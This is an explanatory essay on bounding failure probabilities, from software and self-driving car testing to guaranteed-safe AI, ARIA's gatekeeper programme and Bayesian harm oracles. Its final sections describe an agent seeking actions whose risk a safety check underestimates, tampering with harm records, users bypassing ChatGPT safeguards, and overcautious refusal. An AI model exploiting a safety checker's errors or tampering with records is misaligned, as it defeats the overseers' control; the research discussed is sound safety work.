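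### How much can testing prove?

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how much a clean test record can prove. They assume that the software has a constant failure rate and that a gamma distribution, with parameters a and b, describes the assessor's prior for that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

```
( (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t) )^a
```

For an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge, one model sets the probability that software will run for a further time t, after running for time t₀ without failure, to t₀/(t₀ + t). The software therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has, such as another 1,000 hours after 1,000 hours without failure.

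Aviation requirements are much stricter, commonly fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. But an assessor with no prior evidence would need to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50 per cent chance that the next billion hours will also be free of failure.

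When failures are very rare, testing takes too long even with many copies running at once. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average reached by then. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

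Cars have a less demanding target. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the answer is ln(20)/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

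A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 250 miles a day would cover the distance in a year, so distance is no longer the main obstacle. But the software would have to stay the same throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. A company that updates its cars' software every month would need to justify counting miles driven on earlier versions.

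### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Assessors usually have some evidence before testing starts, such as the record of similar systems, but rarely enough to justify a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only the few beliefs they can defend, then find the worst prior consistent with those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was among the first papers to develop this method, and starts from the premise that claims about safety are rarely certain.

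Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before testing, that a protection system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. The assessor does not specify how the 90 per cent is spread below that rate or how the other 10 per cent is spread above it. The system then handles 5,000 independent demands without failing. How confident can the assessor be that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000?

Imagine a sceptic who may choose any prior that respects the assessor's belief and wants to keep this confidence as low as possible. The sceptic wants a clean record to count for little if the system is good, so the 90 per cent goes where such a record is least likely, at exactly one in 10,000. The other 10 per cent goes where the claim is false but a clean record is most likely, just above one in 1,000. This leaves two points:

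| Failure probability | Prior weight | Chance of 5,000 clean demands | Weight after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.607 | 99.9% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.0067 | 0.1% |

By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible confidence is

```
(0.9 × 0.607) / (0.9 × 0.607 + 0.1 × 0.0067) = 0.999
```

Every other prior that fits the assessor's belief gives at least this much. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves that the worst prior for this type of problem always puts all its probability on two points. The same record left up to 79 per cent doubt with the contaminated uniform prior, which gave low failure rates hardly any weight.

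The result therefore depends on the initial 90 per cent, although less so as the clean record grows:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Lowest confidence in 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean demands | After 5,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 71% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 21% | 91% |
| 1% | 2% | 48% |

No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than one in 10,000, because the sceptic can always keep the 90 per cent probability at that value. To make a stricter claim, an assessor has to justify a stricter belief.

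The developer's record is one place the 90 per cent could come from. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has met its target on all n previous projects, someone who started with no opinion should put the probability that it will do so again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). This reaches 90 per cent after eight successes. But those projects have to be similar to the new one, and someone has to know that they met their targets. If the target is at most one failure in 10,000 demands, showing by testing that a single earlier system met it, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

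If the system fails once in the 5,000 demands, the guaranteed confidence falls from 99.9 per cent to zero, because the sceptic can now place the 90 per cent on a failure probability of practically zero, which the failure almost rules out. The assessor can limit this fall by arguing that no such system is close to perfect. If the failure probability must be at least one in a million, the guaranteed confidence is 57 per cent.

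The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose an assessor with only 10 per cent prior confidence wants the probability of failure on the next demand after 5,000 clean ones. The two-point prior with its bad point just above one in 1,000 gives 1.8 in 10,000. Moving that point to about one in 1,900 gives 3.2 in 10,000, because a system with this lower failure probability is much more likely to have passed the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that reusing a worst prior for a different question can only make the answer too optimistic.

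### From protection systems to self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. They assumed that a company aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and calculated how many miles without a death would give 95 per cent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers:

| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Kalra and Paddock, no prior belief | 275 million |
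| 90% prior confidence that the goal is met | 69 million |
| 10% prior confidence that the goal is met | 476 million |

So the conservative method can require less driving than the standard one if the company can justify its confidence. Relatively simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately might help justify that confidence.

The advantage disappears once the cars have caused deaths. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues suppose that there have been 43 deaths and ask how many miles would show that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. A uniform prior requires 6.4 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. Much of the difference comes from their assumption that the death rate could be as low as one in 10¹⁵ miles. If the lowest possible rate were one in a trillion miles instead, the conservative figure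 would be about 45 billion. The requirement therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody could check by driving.

They also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the company is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs 19 million more miles there. If it is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. The second city can require more miles because the company started with 90 per cent confidence that the car met its goal in the first city, whereas for the second it has only a comparison with the first. The same calculation applies to a software update that is probably an improvement.

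Leaving out information can make a conservative calculation too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. In one scenario, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log records which kind of mistake it was, the assessor needs about ten trillion further correct decisions to regain the original confidence, but if the log records only "failure", the calculation gives about a thousandth of that number.

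A sceptic who knows the type of failure can suppose that a good monitor almost never makes that mistake, so the failure counts heavily against the monitor. An assessor who doesn't know the type should therefore calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest.

The same paper questions whether successive tests are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about this, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as the system passes more tests without failure. It eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures becomes evidence that the conditions have been persistently easy.

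In more ordinary cases, too, an assessor who does not know the prior's exact shape needs more evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many failure-free demands are needed for a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 will also succeed. A uniform prior requires 4,602. If the assessor keeps only three of the probabilities that the uniform prior implies, and allows every prior that agrees with them, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000.

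### Adding quantities when their dependence is unknown

Engineers often need the distribution of a total, such as the time taken by a series of steps. A *p-box*, short for probability box, gives upper and lower limits on the probability that a quantity exceeds each possible value. The true distribution can have any shape between these limits. *Probability bounds analysis* combines p-boxes into limits on the distribution of the total.

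Suppose a shutdown has two steps and fails if together they take 18 seconds or more. For t from 0 to 10, the probability that a given step takes at least t seconds is at least 1 − t/8 (or zero, if t is more than 8) and at most 1 − t/10. Nobody knows how the two times are related.

If the total is at least 18 seconds, then at least one step takes 9 seconds or more. The upper probability of that is 0.1 for each step, so the probability of failure is at most

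```
0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2
```

No tighter bound is possible. If both times follow the upper limit, they are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, and the result depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the two times | Probability that the total is at least 18 seconds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2% |
| Always equal | 10% |
| Whenever one takes 8 seconds or more, the other takes 18 seconds minus that time | 20% |

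The worst case pairs an 8-second step with a 10-second one, and a 9-second step with another 9-second one, so that no long delay is wasted on a total far above the limit. An engineer who checks only independence and perfect correlation would miss this case and conclude that the worst case is 10 per cent. The lower bound is zero because it is possible that neither step ever takes more than 8 seconds.

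Critics object that a range from 0 to 20 per cent does not help anyone decide what to do. Butler and Finelli's work on voting software gives a more extreme case. Three versions of a program each fail on one run in a million, the system runs them once a second, and it fails if two or more fail on the same run. If the versions fail independently, the probability of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli say only that it is between zero and about 1 per cent. The upper end can be lowered to about 0.5 per cent because each system failure requires at least two version failures, which is still half a million times the figure for independent versions.

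A regulator who sets a fixed limit on the upper bound can still make a decision, but may have to reject designs much safer than the equipment they would replace. The range is more useful when engineers can narrow it. They could time both steps together on a few hundred shutdowns and soon learn whether 2 or 20 per cent was closer to the truth. Butler and Finelli's range is much harder to narrow, because showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable enough.

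### Numbers for safety arguments

A *safety case* supports its main claim with smaller claims, many of which are not about frequencies, such as the claim that engineers have found every hazard. Some researchers give each claim a degree of confidence and combine these into a figure for the whole case. Rushby (2017) explains why such a figure would be useful. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for a much less critical level, and nobody has a measure of how much assurance is lost at the lower level.

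Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals for calculating this confidence and found counterexamples in which the methods give implausible results. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they report little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy answers in practice. People who propose these techniques usually support them with one example that gives a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.

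A formula for combining confidence can look reasonable and still fail. Suppose a safety case makes ten claims, each stating that engineers have dealt with one hazard, and the confidence in the whole case is the average of the confidence in each claim. If each claim has 99 per cent confidence, so does the whole case. If a test then proves that the fire protection does not work, confidence in that claim falls to zero, but the average falls only to 89 per cent, even though the system is now known to be unsafe.

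Fréchet's limits avoid this mistake. Confidence that all ten claims are true cannot exceed confidence in the weakest claim, so it falls to zero after the fire test. Before the test, it was between 90 and 99 per cent, depending on how the doubts about the ten claims were related. But these limits assume that the 99 per cent confidence in each claim is justified, and they do not account for hazards that nobody has listed.

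## Can AI systems be given such guarantees?

No general-purpose AI model in public use appears to have a safety bound of the kind described so far. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. Regulators are left with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches.

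Nuclear engineers can name most of the ways a reactor might fail before they estimate how likely each one is. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI because a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and its output can hide its errors. Some assessors therefore sort risks into broad bands and document their assumptions. Studies of catastrophic risk mostly describe several scenarios in words, which leaves the uncertainty implicit.

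### How current estimates express uncertainty

Some recent work produces numerical risk estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how much an AI model of a given ability would help at each step of a harmful scenario. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval, discusses them with the others, and estimates again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents its attack scenarios as Bayesian networks and samples from them to estimate the total risk and its uncertainty.

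Such intervals could also define a credal set. Suppose an attack has four stages, and experts think each stage has a 10 per cent chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, with an interval from 5 to 20 per cent. Their best guess for the chance that the whole attack succeeds is one in 10,000. In the worst case, every stage has a 20 per cent chance, and the attack's chance of success is one in 625, 16 times as high. Random samples from the intervals will usually give a lower figure, because they rarely combine all four upper limits.

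Even the worst case would cover only this sequence of stages. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes its intervals as the expert's uncertainty "within the bounds of the model", so they do not allow for a route to harm that nobody has thought of.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot rule out serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose *guaranteed safe AI*, which requires a verifier to show that a system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can occur.

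The verifier may produce a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a sound upper bound on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that converges to a correct bound as computing time increases. This guarantee is weaker because the estimate may still be too low when someone relies on it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks low, a model that experts have fully audited ranks higher, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics ranks higher still. The top level requires the safety specification to hold in every possible world, which amounts to using the vacuous credal set. Few useful systems could meet this requirement.

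Dalrymple and colleagues say a key challenge is handling both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in the world model. Suppose tests show that a delivery robot's sensor fails on one road crossing in 10,000, but nobody knows how often pedestrians will step in front of such robots. Engineers can use the measured failure rate and assume the worst about pedestrians, which gives a collision probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per crossing. If they assumed the worst about the sensor too, the bound would be 1. If they used probabilities for everything, they would have to invent one for the pedestrians.

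The order in which the two kinds of uncertainty are resolved also matters. An adversary who must call a coin toss in advance is right half the time, but one who calls it after seeing the coin land is always right. A modelling language therefore has to record what each unknown choice can depend on.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is developing these ideas in a £59 million programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the original plan, which was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that allows another AI system to operate only within agreed limits. One group of researchers would develop modelling languages and proof checkers. Another would train AI models to build world models, find proofs and control complex systems. A third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

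By November 2025, ARIA had stopped looking for a team to do the machine-learning work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the required abilities would probably arrive without special funding. Under Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million set aside for this work goes to modelling and proof tools instead. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

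In the revised thesis, Ammann still wants a framework for both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and lists the move from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models among the programme's ambitions. The first applications may hardly need imprecise models, however, because a proof that a firewall handles every possible input correctly involves no probabilities. Imprecise models would matter more in later work on energy systems or epidemics, where people's behaviour affects the outcome.

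ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active theory project led by Sam Staton, who co-developed the programs with unknown probabilities described earlier. A learning theory project led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has closed. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by two other funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and does not yet appear to have produced a safety bound for a working AI system.

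### Keeping every plausible theory

An AI system that acts in unfamiliar situations needs a way to judge each action before taking it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* proposes a rule for this. Each theory gives a probability for every possible observation, and for harm after every possible action. The system updates its theories with Bayes' rule and then checks each proposed action:

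1. Rank the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Reject the action if any theory in the kept set gives it a probability of harm above a chosen limit C.

Let P(i\*) be the prior weight of the true theory i\*, and let δ be an acceptable chance of error. Proposition 4.5 states that if α < δP(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

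```
true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the kept set
```

The proof uses the fact that, if the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior weight never increases. The chance that this weight ever falls below δ times its prior value is therefore at most δ. If it never does, the weight always stays above α, and because all the weights add up to 1, the true theory always passes the test in step 2. The observations need not be independent, so the result applies to an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns.

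The rule determines when evidence is strong enough to drop a dangerous theory. For the engineer who gave the difficult-demands model a weight of 10 per cent and the independence model 90 per cent, a δ of 1 per cent means that α must be below one in 1,000 to cover the case in which the difficult-demands theory is true. The engineer can drop that theory after about 48,000 demands without a joint failure, and the bound then falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. A plant that did have difficult demands would run that long without a joint failure a little less than 1 per cent of the time.

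Since nobody knows which theory is true, α has to be small enough for every theory that might be true. With a million equally likely theories and the same δ, α must be below one in 100 million, so the system drops theories very slowly. If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise that weight, and no value of α works.

The paper tests the rule on an "exploding bandit", a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten known features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. A machine's average reward is the number of those features that equal 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the agent dies, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible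 lists and plays for up to 25 rounds.

Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the system kept many theories and rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the system kept few theories and rejected few actions, and the agent often died. With intermediate values, the rule performed much like one that averaged over all the theories, but sometimes with lower rewards and more deaths.

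The harm limit C also had to be small. Even a rule given the true theory allowed many deaths when C was 10 per cent, because taking a 10 per cent risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93 per cent chance of dying.

Each list has a prior weight of 1 in 1,024, so Proposition 4.5 guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α. For 95 per cent confidence, α must be below about 1 in 20,000, and there is no guarantee if α is above 1 in 1,024. In the experiment, the bound held much more often than guaranteed. But when α was large, it usually understated the danger of actions that really had a 50 per cent chance of causing harm.

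### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The harm bound requires a theory that gives the right probability for everything the agent might observe. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for learners that have no such theory. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world without describing the rest. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a hot stove. People learn that touching it burns them even though they don't have a probability for everything else that might happen.

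In the simplest version, a hypothesis gives a credal set of possible outcomes for each action. The action's value is its lowest expected reward over that set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe learning as a game of T rounds. In each round the learner chooses an action, an adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The learner's *regret* is

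```
T × V* − expected total reward
```

where V\* is the highest average reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. In the earlier slot-machine example, V\* is 0.4, so a player who always chooses the second machine never has positive regret, even if the first machine pays more often.

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if a single method brings the average regret per round to zero or below in the long run, whichever hypothesis is true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives two learnability results. The first covers hypotheses in which the possible outcomes depend only on the current action. The second covers worlds with a finite number of hidden states, provided the learner can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does. This condition excludes traps (actions with irreversible consequences), which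 safety bounds are often meant to guard against.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that for a large class of problems, regret need grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. At that rate, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm that nearly achieves this rate when rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

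A simpler version of their algorithm shows why low regret is not the same as safety. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible and chooses the action with the best worst case over that region. It repeats the action many times, then enlarges the region if the average outcome lies outside it. Its estimates of the worst-case reward are not sound bounds. The region starts too small, so the estimates tend to be too high during learning, and the algorithm learns nothing about a harmful possibility that the adversary has not yet used.

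### Does this solve non-realizability?

Infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with a weaker assumption. Kosoy and Pathak still require the class to contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed. For example, the hypothesis "the stove burns" can be true even if the rest of the world is too complex to model. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but under it V\* is the worst possible reward. As with any credal set, the guarantee is useful only if some hypothesis is both true and informative.

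A learner with low regret can still behave badly in a world that its hypotheses describe poorly. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a flaw of this kind. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a bad day brings a loss of 10, a good day brings no loss, and a careless action adds 1 to the day's loss. The learner acts carelessly as long as good and bad days alternate, so if they always alternate, it incurs the extra loss of 1 every day.

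Now suppose each hypothesis only limits the chance of a bad day. If that chance must stay below 1, the alternating pattern will almost certainly break before long, and the learner will stop being careless. If the chance can reach 1, an adversary would rather make every day bad, for a loss of 10 per day, than alternate, for an average loss of 6. The careless habit therefore adds almost nothing to the learner's regret under any of these hypotheses.

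Adding the hypothesis that every second day is good solves this particular problem. The worst an adversary can then do to a careful learner is alternate good and bad days, which causes an average loss of 5, compared with 6 for a careless learner. The hypothesis class must therefore contain hypotheses detailed enough to account for good events as well as bad ones. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the current guarantees "pretty weak" but considers them an improvement on the classical ones.

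### Updating without breaking the plan

The infra-Bayesian update also avoids dynamic inconsistency, in which a cautious plan no longer looks best after an observation. Each distribution in the set comes with an *offset*, which records value from possibilities that observations have ruled out:

```
new offset = old offset + expected value on the branches just ruled out
```

The operator in the earlier example had planned to use pump Y for type B demands. When a type B demand arrives, the operator carries forward 5q failures per 1,000 demands, where q is the water temperature, for the type A demands that might have arrived instead. Pump Y's total is 5q + 5(1 − q), which is always 5, while pump X's total is 5q + 3, which can reach 8. The operator therefore keeps to the plan. With only one distribution in the set, the offset is the same for both pumps, and the choice is the same as under Bayes'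 rule.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the first working agent to use this update. When the agent had only one distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. In the slot-machine task with interval constraints, it did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents whose priors put all their weight on one corner of the allowed range. But according to the paper, a uniform prior would have led to the same choice as the infra-Bayesian rule.

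In another task, the agent chooses between two machines without knowing which is which. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, and the other with probability 0.7. In a "risky" world, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it chooses the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. Of the two Bayesian agents used for comparison, one always chooses the action that looks best, and the other uses *Thompson sampling*, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior weight and acts as if it were true.

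| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
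| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

Regret here measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and much better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent. A player who chooses the worse machine 99 times has a regret of 39.6.

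Every agent's hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds, so the experiment tests what happens when the prior is badly wrong, but not when the true world is missing from the hypotheses. The agent also handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

### Defining harm and modelling the world

Aviation regulators can define a catastrophic failure in a few words, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it is much harder to specify when a chatbot's advice is harmful. Whether it is harmful can depend on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The researchers suggest starting with narrower properties, such as a robot never colliding with anyone, and using several specifications when no single one is adequate.

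The Bayesian harm bound can also treat the meaning of harm as something to learn. If several interpretations remain plausible, the system uses the one that gives the action the highest probability of harm. But data may not distinguish real harm from recorded harm, because a theory of each would make the same predictions as long as the records were accurate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* shows that, with a small enough α, the system would very probably keep both theories until the records first failed. It could then refuse to tamper with the records, provided tampering is harmful under the theory of real harm.

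Some critics may doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include uncertainty about itself, and that every approach to AI safety depends on some assumptions about the world. These points are fair, but a model that admits enough uncertainty may give a bound close to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check them. This argument is strongest for deliberate plans. A system can also cause harm through side effects that neither it nor its designers predicted, and its own model may be too opaque for people to audit.

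### Loopholes and refusals

An agent that searches for high-reward actions may find the ones whose risk the system underestimates. Suppose the risk estimate is far too low for one action in 10,000. This may hardly matter if the agent's choices are unrelated to these errors. But an agent that considers 100,000 actions will come across about ten such actions, and if they tend to have high rewards, it will choose them often.

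Proposition 4.5 still holds under searching, because its bound covers every action at once. The danger comes from the neural networks that would have to approximate the posterior weights and find the most cautious theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists this as an open problem. Dalrymple's plan was for AI models to produce proofs that a simple, trusted program could check. This guards against mistakes in the calculation, but an agent could still exploit an error in the world model.

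Excessive refusal is harder to avoid, because some theories that fit all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* suggests letting a mentor demonstrate safe actions, which would give the agent evidence against such theories. Dalrymple instead proposed switching to a backup controller whenever the verifier cannot approve the main one. The backup would perform less well but satisfy the specification in a wider range of situations. On an electricity grid, doing nothing can cause a blackout, so the backup controller would need its own safety bound.
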